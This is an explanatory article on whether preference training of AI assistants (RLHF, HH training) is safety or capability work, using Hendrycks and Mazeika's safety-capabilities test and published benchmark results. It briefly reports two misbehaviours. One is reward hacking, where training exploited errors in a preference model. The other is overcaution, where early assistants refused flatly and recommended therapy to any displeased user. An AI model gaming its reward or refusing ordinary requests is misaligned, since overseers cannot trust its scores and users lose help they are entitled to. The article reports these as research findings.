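# Is training AI assistants to be helpful and harmless safety work or capability work?

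## What are preference-trained assistants and capabilities externalities?

A preference-trained assistant is a language model trained first to predict ordinary text and then to give the kind of response people prefer when they compare two. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Much of the method came from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

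The same method turned language models into products. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of preference-trained models, the default on its API, the service that connects customers' software to its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) offered customers an assistant based on the company's research into "helpful, honest, and harmless" systems. Anthropic reported that early customers found Claude less likely to produce harmful output, and also easier to talk to and steer. It is therefore hard to tell at first sight whether this is safety research with a commercial benefit or product development that also improves safety. The answer depends partly on how the training changes a model and partly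 on what counts as a capability.

### How the training works

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It often responds strangely to a request, because the text most likely to follow a request on a web page may not be an answer. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang instead. InstructGPT replied with one plain sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

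To get from the first kind of response to the second, developers ask people to pick the better of two responses to the same request. This approach predates language assistants. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human choices between short stretches of an agent's behaviour in place of the environment's usual reward. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 directly on these. They then ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

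The choices serve to train a second model, the preference model, which reads a request and a response and outputs a single number, the score. For each pair of responses the training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the rejected response scores higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change it.

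The sigmoid of the gap also predicts which response a person will choose. If response A scores one point more than response B, the preference model predicts a σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The loss is about 0.31 if the person chooses A and about 1.31 if they choose B, in which case training pushes the scores more strongly, and in B's favor. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Human choices are noisy enough that near-certainty would usually be a mistake. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

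In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the reward as

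reward = preference score − λ × D(current model ‖ starting model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. To estimate it, one samples responses from the current model, takes for each the logarithm of how much likelier it has become since training began, and averages the results. A response that has become 20 times as likely contributes about 3. The constant λ sets the price of drift. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually came to less than a tenth of a point. They suspected that they could have done without it.

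The penalty exists because a preference model only approximates the judgments of the people whose choices it was trained on. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained an assistant using the first model's scores as the reward, and scored its responses with both models. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that training had begun to exploit errors in the first model's scoring without improving the responses.

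### Helpful, honest and harmless

The procedure doesn't specify what people should prefer. The OpenAI and Anthropic teams both took their criteria from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defines an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

- **Helpful:** the assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, provided that this is not harmful, and does so concisely. It asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding.
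- **Honest:** the assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of confidence, so that what it puts at 80% turns out correct 80% of the time. It does not overstate its own knowledge or abilities.
- **Harmless:** the assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

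Askell and colleagues regard all of these criteria as at least somewhat subjective and expected them to conflict. If someone wants help building a bomb to use against others, an assistant can't be both helpful to that person and harmless to the others. The criteria also overlap with capability, since being accurate requires knowledge and attempting a task well requires skill. When the group wrote roughly 200 comparisons to test the criteria, they did not try to separate alignment from capability, and larger models did somewhat better on the tests even without alignment-related prompting.

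For their 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not focus on honesty, which they thought other techniques might serve better, though they told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. In the helpfulness task, a crowdworker held an open-ended conversation with a model, asking for things such as advice or edits to a document. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In the harmlessness task, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. In training, the other response counted as the better one.

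The first round of collection produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, which used improved models, added about 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of comparisons, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Anthropic published the comparisons, now known as the HH dataset.

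Bai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of asking workers to choose the worse response when collecting harmlessness data. The data contain many examples of what an assistant should not say but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, so a flat refusal is enough to score well. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have workers choose the better response in both the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks.

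The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflict. A preference model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the team trained on a mixture. Preference training for both goals together is called HH training, and a model with preference training for helpfulness but not harmlessness is called a helpful-only model. InstructGPT was close to helpful-only. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness to the user first when the criteria conflicted in training, and left the refusal of harmful requests to later work.

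### General capabilities, externalities, taxes and bonuses

The term "capabilities externality" comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022). *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives examples of general capabilities, including accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. A model gains general capabilities if it improves at mathematics, reading comprehension and planning all at once, but not if it only gets better at spotting toxic comments.

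The boundary of the concept is less clear. The question sheet that accompanies their proposal, which *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) fills in for its own case, lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" alongside reasoning and planning. By that list, an assistant that gets better at doing what users ask has become more capable by definition, whether or not its knowledge or reasoning has improved. Someone who uses "capability" only for knowledge and reasoning could see no gain in the same assistant. Some of the disagreement over preference training is probably about what the word means.

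A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work aimed at safety. For example, a researcher may make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts, which also help it with other tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater intelligence has a mixed effect on safety, since it helps a model both avoid mistakes and do damage. They therefore don't treat such gains as bad in themselves, but they ask safety researchers to show an improvement beyond what general progress would have brought anyway. Preference training was one of their examples of a safety goal with a predictable externality. They argued that training on people's preferences over everyday tasks can amount to making a model more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". This is a plausible guess about what the people who compare responses reward, but it doesn't establish how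 large the effect is.

Developers had the opposite worry, that alignment training would make their models worse. An alignment tax is a loss in capability scores after such training, and an alignment bonus is a gain. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English, while the larger assistants trained by Bai and colleagues scored higher than their base models on most of the standard question-answering tests in the study. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, cared about the tax because it gives people a reason to use more capable, unaligned models. They removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning.

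A rise in test scores from an alignment method can be seen as either a bonus or an externality. A developer who hopes that others will adopt the method would welcome the rise, while someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast would see it as a side effect to keep small. Askell and colleagues acknowledged a risk of this kind in their own work, writing that their comparisons of how different training methods improve with model size might help others to improve capabilities "without regard for safety".

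### Ability, usefulness and the speed of the field

"Advancing capabilities" can mean expanding what a model can do, making it more useful to customers, or speeding up the whole field, and these can happen separately.

InstructGPT is the clearest case of a model becoming more useful without becoming more capable. The contractors preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had learned to follow requests, but it very likely did not know more or reason better than GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could not easily bring out through careful wording. It noted that this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, which leaves little room to teach anything new.

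A comparison at equal size gives this account some further support. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was first given a prompt with a few examples meant to get it to follow instructions. A better prompt closed part of the gap without any training. The rest may reflect new ability or existing ability that the prompt failed to bring out, and preference ratings are not enough to determine which.

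Usefulness also depends on what customers want. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering, which academic tests tend to favour because a computer can mark them, made up about 18%. A method could therefore leave a model's test scores unchanged and still be worth a lot to the company that sells the model.

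The speed of the field is how quickly the best systems improve across all developers. A more useful product might increase that speed by attracting money and engineers, even if no model has become more capable. If rivals already had the same method or were about to find it, even a real gain in capability might barely affect the field's speed. Hendrycks and Mazeika are worried about this speed when they warn that safety work can hasten the onset of AI risks. The measurements they recommend, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, assess the capability of one model at a time. Drawing conclusions about the field's speed from them also requires knowing how customers, investors and competitors responded.

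## How does the safety-capabilities test work?

The safety-capabilities test compares how much safer a method makes a model on some measure with how much more capable it makes the model in general. A method passes if it improves safety by more than the gain in capability alone would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika set out the test in 2022. Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts that Hendrycks co-wrote the same year, applies it to one research area after another and comments on preference training along the way.

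### The origin of the test

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. He thought people have more influence over how fast particular technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, this means favouring vaccines and sensors over biological weapons.

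Bostrom regarded a development as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply similar reasoning to individual research papers. If a method makes a model safer, but no safer than any equally capable model would be, it doesn't change the balance between safety and capability.

Other parts of Bostrom's view did not carry over. He made an exception for neutral developments by "countries we identify as responsible", because such developments would extend those countries' lead over potential enemies. He also thought getting superintelligence early was desirable because it could help with other risks, so differential development was not originally an argument for slowing AI.

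Hendrycks and Mazeika start from an old distinction in ethics between intellectual and moral virtues. Someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or just. Most of the field already works on the AI equivalent of the intellectual virtues, so they want safety researchers to work on what greater intelligence would not bring by default. They compare this division of labour to computer security, where specialists work alongside other software engineers. They don't ask anyone to stop improving capabilities, and they warn against setting safety and capabilities up as opposing camps.

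### Moving along the trendline or rising above it

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* illustrates the test with a diagram that plots three models on a safety metric and general capabilities. Model A is the starting point. Models B and C both score higher on safety, but B has the same capabilities as A, while C is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that B is more clearly an improvement, and that C's overall effect on safety is harder to judge because its extra capability could prevent harm or add to it.

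A real example of the test uses image classifiers tested on ImageNet. The safety goal is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that a person can check them or the system can fall back on a cautious action. The usual metric, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

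Among ordinary classifiers, more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could report progress on this safety goal just by training a more accurate classifier. But some methods detect anomalies much better than their accuracy would predict. One such method trains the detector on a varied collection of real outliers, which also helps it spot kinds of anomaly it has never seen.

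The trendline also gives a reason to look for such methods. Extended to 100% accuracy, it reaches an AUROC of only about 88%, so a perfect classifier on the trendline would still rank an ordinary image as stranger than an anomalous one about one time in eight.

### The test as a formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the test in words and pictures. In symbols, it comes to this:

D = ΔS − β × ΔC

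Here ΔS is the change in the safety score that a method produces, and ΔC is the change in the capability score. The slope of the trendline, β, is how many points the safety score rises across ordinary models for each extra point of capability. The product β × ΔC is therefore the safety gain expected from the added capability alone. Subtracting this from ΔS leaves D, the differential safety progress.

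Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 73%, and the trendline has a slope of 0.5. These numbers and those in the table are invented. Training on more images raises accuracy by 8 points and AUROC by 4. The trendline predicts an AUROC gain of 0.5 × 8 = 4 points, so D is zero and the model has moved along the line. Training on outliers raises accuracy by 1 point and AUROC by 5. The trendline predicts an AUROC gain of only half a point, so D is 4.5 and the model has risen above the line. If the researchers published only the AUROC figures, the two methods would look about equally good for safety.

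| Invented method | Capability gain (ΔC) | Safety gain (ΔS) | Gain expected by default (β × ΔC) | Differential progress (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training images | +8 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Training on outliers | +1 | +5 | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| New architecture | +8 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| Hardening against attack | −4 | +3 | −2 | +5 |

The new architecture passes because it improves safety by 2 points more than the trendline predicts. It is also a considerably better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want to be "even more precautionary" to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Under this stricter test, ΔC should be close to zero, so the new architecture fails.

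The stricter version also has a practical advantage, because the slope hardly matters for a method that barely changes capability. Two researchers could reasonably disagree about the slope, since it depends on which models they include and how they measure capability. If the slope is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the new architecture's D drops from 2 to −0.4 and it fails even the basic test, while outlier training still scores 4.2.

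Hardening against attack gets the highest D in the table partly because it makes the classifier worse. A similar real method is adversarial training, which prepares a network for malicious inputs by training it on images altered to cause mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training require considerably more computation, but they still count it as improving the balance. They also note that most real-world image classifiers don't use it for those reasons. A method can therefore do very well on the formula but have little effect in practice because developers won't accept its alignment tax.

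Although Hendrycks and Mazeika sometimes speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", dividing one score by the other would be a mistake, because the ratio can rise when both scores fall. The classifier in the example starts with an AUROC of 73% and an accuracy of 70%, a ratio of 1.04. If damage moved it down the trendline to an AUROC of 68% and an accuracy of 60%, the ratio would rise to 1.13. Subtracting the expected gain avoids this problem.

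### What researchers should measure and disclose

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves its safety metric, such as AUROC, and whether it can increase general capabilities, using a measure such as ImageNet accuracy or reward in Atari games. The second question is broader than whether the model the researchers tested became more capable, because a training technique might help a larger model a lot even if it did nothing for a small test model.

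A researcher's motive doesn't determine whether a project counts as safety or capability work. Researchers developed pretraining (first training a model on a large general dataset) mainly to make models more accurate and adaptable, but it also makes them more robust. Work meant to improve safety can also advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true).

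The paper also includes an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire that researchers can attach to their own papers to cover what can't be expressed in numbers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Of the sheet's 15 questions, eight concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

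Two of the six questions on the balance require a written answer. The researcher explains how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and then names a way in which it might hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The other four are boxes to tick if:

- the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study;
- it helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as planning, efficiency or helpfulness;
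- in humans, general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts the skill in question;
- the safety gain comes along with, or as a result of, progress in other capabilities.

No single answer is decisive. The sheet also has no place for the two measurements, so a researcher can complete it with arguments alone.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, including two of their own, and judged all five favourably. One of their own papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with annotations for the morality of each action. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that this contributes to capabilities research, but they treat the contribution as minor because other tools already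 offered similar speedups. By this reasoning, an externality counts only to the extent that others would not have produced it anyway. That is sensible, but it gives authors a lot of latitude because they have to guess what others would have done.

Some later papers give short answers on the sheet. *Representation Engineering* (2023), whose authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, describes ways to read and alter a model's internal representations. According to its sheet, the underlying model stays fixed and only has its behaviour "nudged", so its capabilities do not broadly improve. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that its authors deliberately removed all ideas for improving capabilities from the paper. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* concedes only that a better model of society might help people to integrate technology into it. Others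 could check the claim about a fixed model by testing the model before and after the nudging, but readers have to take the removal of ideas on trust.

### The verdict on preference training

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite InstructGPT and Bai and colleagues' assistant as examples of training on people's preferences for general tasks, such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. They note that companies had long used similar feedback to improve search, advertising, recommendations and translation. They think researchers often present these task preferences as "human values".

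The objection to preference training is that much of what it teaches a language model is how to do tasks well, although it was meant to teach what people value. Someone who compares two summaries will usually pick the more accurate and better organised one, so training on those choices pushes the model towards accuracy and organisation. The Pragmatic AI Safety series concludes that preference learning often fails the test, and considers the problem worst when people rate how useful a model is. The series also counts helpfulness itself as a general capability.

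This is an argument that ΔC in the formula is greater than zero. If it is right, preference training fails the stricter version of the test, which allows almost no gain in capability, but it could still pass the basic version if the safety gain were large enough. Checking this would also require figures for ΔS and β, which neither the paper nor the series provides for a preference-trained assistant.

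The argument also applies more naturally to helpfulness training than to harmlessness training. Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons resemble the task preferences that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe. In the harmlessness comparisons, a cleverer response would not necessarily have ranked higher. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not discuss the two kinds of training separately.

The series also objects to relying on people's preferences, for reasons unrelated to capability. Preferences can be inconsistent or ill-considered, and they depend heavily on the situation, so preferences about today's tasks may be a poor guide in a world that advanced AI has changed.

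Some researchers who work on preference training have applied the test to their own work. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied what happens when the people who provide feedback know more about some parts of a task than about others. They simulated four teachers, each reliable on only some comparisons, and used their feedback to train agents on two simple control tasks. An agent learning to walk earned an average reward of 259 when the algorithm chose teachers at random, and 890 when it always chose the teacher with the most expertise on the comparison in question.

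The diagram's two axes can be hard to draw. In this study, the reward measures how well the agent walks, and it is also the only measure of how well the agent has learned what its teachers want, so there is no separate safety score to plot against capability.

In the x-risk sheet at the end of their paper, Daniels-Koch and Freedman say they hope to make RLHF more capable. They argue that this would help safety because AI developers can easily train models on goals that are simple to measure, such as clicks or profit, while goals like useful alignment research are hard to specify. Better learning from feedback should help the second kind of task catch up. They cite Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument and concede that preference training had already made language models significantly more capable. They write that researchers often describe these gains as reducing the alignment tax,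 but that the gains plausibly bring transformative AI closer too. They also worry that the method lets people with less expertise train advanced systems for antisocial purposes.

They expected improvements of this kind to reduce existential risk overall, but were unsure. They also thought the details of their project were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views about preference training in general. This seems right, and it limits how useful the test is for a single paper, because a disagreement about a whole line of research also applies to each new paper in it.

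### Would training on ethical values avoid the problem?

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend modelling enduring human values rather than task preferences. These values include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and the "normative factors" that moral philosophers study, such as impartiality, promises and special obligations to one's children. A developer could use such a model as an artificial conscience, which checks an agent's possible actions and blocks the immoral ones. Another proposal is a "moral parliament", in which parts of a system represent different ethical views and reach a decision together.

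Hendrycks and his co-author consider externalities "readily avoidable" in this area as long as researchers stay away from task preferences. They reason that ethical judgments contain much less information than task preferences about how to perform tasks. In Jiminy Cricket, an annotation marks killing as bad however skilfully the agent does it. An agent trained on thousands of these annotations will learn little about writing code or summarising documents.

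This seems a fair answer to the original objection, but it has several problems. One is that, according to the series, moral decision-making should improve with general capability, because a model that understands the world better can also understand how morality applies to it. This isn't an externality, since the influence runs from capability to ethics, but it means the slope β may be steep. If ten extra points of capability raised an ethics score by eight points anyway, a new method for teaching ethics would have to beat that rate to count as differential progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks do rise with capability in this way.

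The more ambitious versions of the programme raise another difficulty. The series describes models that would make superhuman forecasts of how an action will affect people's wellbeing in the long run. The authors list general prediction as a general capability, and a system that could forecast wellbeing that well could probably forecast many other things. The authors recognise this danger and advise researchers to build ethical models on top of AI systems' existing predictive abilities, rather than develop better ones for the purpose.

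The format of the data probably matters too. If researchers collected ethical judgments by asking people to compare two written answers to a moral dilemma, people might favour the more intelligent answer, as they do with summaries. Fixed labels on actions avoid this, but they cover a narrower range of situations.

Finally, ethical values and task preferences guide different choices. An assistant that knows lying is wrong still doesn't know whether a user wants a short answer or a long one. The series lists several related criticisms without endorsing them. One is that models should learn how people really behave instead of following abstract theories. Another is that ethics is too unsettled to hand over to machines, which would make preferences the better target after all. A usable product would need some preference training anyway, so the ethical alternative is more of a supplement than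 a replacement.

### The objections that the authors answer

Some researchers argue that they need more capable models before they can study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems can be studied now, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities, since capabilities research is far from neglected. According to the series, there would be more reason to accept capability advances if safety research ever became impossible without them, but spending years on general capabilities to prepare for a safety problem is neither cautious nor necessary.

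Organisations that believe they have the best motives make a second argument, that they must advance capabilities to stay ahead of less careful rivals. This resembles the exception Bostrom made for responsible countries. Hendrycks and Mazeika find it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They add that even if someone could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

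Safety work could also backfire by making models seem safer than they are, so that companies release them sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat this as a future problem because in 2022 many companies had no safety effort credible enough to reassure anyone. Their example was Google Brain, which had no safety research team at the time. Their reply has weakened as companies have built such teams and advertised their work.

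The objection most relevant to AI assistants is that safety has commercial value. Companies are more likely to deploy a system that people regard as safe, so even a method that adds nothing to capability could speed up AI development. The Pragmatic AI Safety series accepts this, but considers the effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. It also argues that the same objection would apply to any public discussion of existential risk, which draws attention to AI and might attract investment, yet few people would conclude that nobody should discuss the risk.

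The second reply is convincing against anyone who would reject all safety work that has commercial value. The first reply is an estimate, and the series offers no evidence for it. It may hold for anomaly detection, which few customers specifically request, but less clearly for training that turns a base model into a product people will pay for. The formula can't answer the question, because commercial appeal is neither a safety score nor a capability score.

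### Who has used the test

The closest thing to an official use of the test came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which offered $20 million for research on safe machine learning together with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Their call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric. This rules out methods that only move along the trendline.

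The rule is looser than the test in one respect, since proposals don't have to include a measurement of general capabilities. It is hard to tell how reviewers would have treated preference training, because the preference score it maximises is neither a standard accuracy metric nor purely a measure of safety. According to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, whose members took part in two of the winning projects, the programme awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in its first year. One that NSF described is a Harvard study of mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, and that kind of work is fairly easy to separate from capability work.

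Contests have been less strict. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, which announced an event at a major machine learning conference, offered $50,000 to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. They had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or about strategies to reduce it, but they did not have to show that their work improved safety more than capability.

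The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, later ran SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks that opened in March 2024 (*USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*). It received nearly a hundred submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them in 2025. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the results. A benchmark whose scores simply rise with general capability could do well on all three criteria, unless the judges
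 accounted for the gains that would happen anyway when they assessed the benefit of progress.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024) continues the idea as advice on what to study. It urges safety researchers to "prioritize differential safety progress" and to choose problems that greater capability will not solve by default. It adds that, ideally, researchers would find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, which seems at first to contradict that advice.

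The formula helps to reconcile the two. A technique of this kind makes the trendline steeper, so later models gain more safety from each gain in capability. If it raised the slope from 0.5 to 0.7, to use invented numbers again, a model that gained ten points of capability would gain seven points of safety instead of five. The extra two points are differential progress by the old standard, and they would recur with every further ten points of capability. A researcher who followed only the stricter advice, and avoided every method that works together with capability, could miss such techniques.

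## Does preference training make models more capable?

Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that preference training raises general capabilities, but they gave no figures. The teams behind the first assistants had already published some. After preference training, Anthropic's large models scored higher on most tests and its small ones scored lower, while OpenAI's InstructGPT scored lower on several tests until the team changed the training. Most of the gains seem to come from better use of abilities the base models already had. More recent experiments, on models trained to reason at length, have found losses more often than gains.

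### Losses for small models, gains for large ones

Bai and colleagues gave HH training to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and compared them with their base models on seven tests. These covered academic subjects (MMLU), school science (OpenBookQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC), trivia (TriviaQA), common sense about everyday scenes (HellaSwag) and guessing the last word of a passage (Lambada). They ran each test both zero-shot, where the model gets only the question, and few-shot, where it first gets several solved questions from the same test.

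Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored lower after preference training, a drop the team called a "severe" alignment tax. The two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, scored higher than their base models on the zero-shot tests, but about the same on the few-shot tests, where the prompt includes a few examples. However, they did not improve on zero-shot TriviaQA, perhaps because trivia depends on remembering facts and models don't learn many facts from preference training.

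The paper presents these scores as graphs and describes the improvements as "modest". The set-up may also explain part of the contrast between small and large models. The multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models learned from comparisons between responses unlike their own. Bai and colleagues raised both points.

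Coding was a harder test of the bonus because the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. The team took models with extra training on Python code, gave them the usual HH training in ordinary language, and tested them on HumanEval, where a model reads the first line and description of a Python function and writes the rest. A computer then runs the completed function. As on the other tests, HH training made small models worse and large ones better.

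The usual HumanEval measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. HH training makes a model's responses less varied, which could distort the comparison. The team therefore tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each 52-billion-parameter model and kept the best result at each k. The HH-trained model did better at every k they tested, from 1 to 100. It had no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, although one might expect a helpful assistant to write correct code anyway.

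In a more telling comparison in an appendix, the Python model got no preference training, only a prompt with sample conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, including a couple of coding examples. It did slightly better than the HH-trained model.

### What a prompt can do without training

Askell and colleagues had already studied this kind of prompt in 2021. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. It made small Python models much worse on HumanEval and on QuixBugs, a second coding test, but it noticeably improved the results of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada at every model size, but changes in the test's formatting affected those scores far more.

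Prompting thus affected coding the same way HH training later did, making small models worse and large models better. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't have taught the large models any Python beyond what the prompt contained. More likely, it led them to treat the task as a request for working code. The internet contains plenty of bad code, and training a model only to predict text doesn't teach it to favor good code over bad.

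Askell and colleagues also found a way to build the effect of a prompt into a model. In "context distillation", a copy of the model learns to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gives with it. Bai and colleagues started reinforcement learning from such copies, so the differences they measured between a finished assistant and its raw base model included any effect of the built-in prompt as well as the effect of the human comparisons.

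### Why InstructGPT lost points

Ouyang and colleagues reported exact scores for InstructGPT. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of the 175-billion-parameter models on five tests: SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that require counting or comparing numbers in a passage), HellaSwag, translation from French to English, and RTE (judging whether a passage implies a statement).

| Test | Form | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF plus text prediction |
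|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE | Zero-shot | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
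| RTE | Few-shot | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone cost the model about 18 points on few-shot SQuAD and 13 on few-shot translation. The last column shows the team's remedy, which was to keep training the model on GPT-3's original task during reinforcement learning:

objective = reward + γ × log-probability of ordinary text

The constant γ sets the weight of the original task. The team set it to 27.8 and used eight passages of ordinary text for every response the model wrote in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. Raising the penalty for drifting away from the starting model would have been simpler. But when the team raised it to 100 times its normal level on the 1.3-billion-parameter version, the lost scores still didn't fully recover, and the preference score fell considerably. Keeping the model close to where it started was evidently not enough without continued training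 on ordinary text.

Even with the remedy, the zero-shot DROP score was little more than half of GPT-3's. But when the prompt included a few solved examples, the gap shrank from 12 points to 2, so the model had probably not lost much of its skill at reading and counting. Some of the loss may come from the style of its answers. DROP scores an answer by the words it shares with the expected one, which is often a short phrase such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a chatty full sentence loses points. Solved examples show the model that it can answer with a short phrase.

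It is not obvious why training lowered InstructGPT's benchmark scores but raised those of Anthropic's large models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. The teams used different sets of tests, but both included HellaSwag, where RLHF alone lowered OpenAI's score and raised Anthropic's. One possible reason is that OpenAI first trained its models on example answers written by contractors, a step that Anthropic skipped. That step alone lowered GPT-3's zero-shot HellaSwag score from 78.1 to 75.3. Whether RLHF improves or harms capabilities seems to depend on details of the training, so these results don't support a general claim either way.

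### Adding ability or drawing it out

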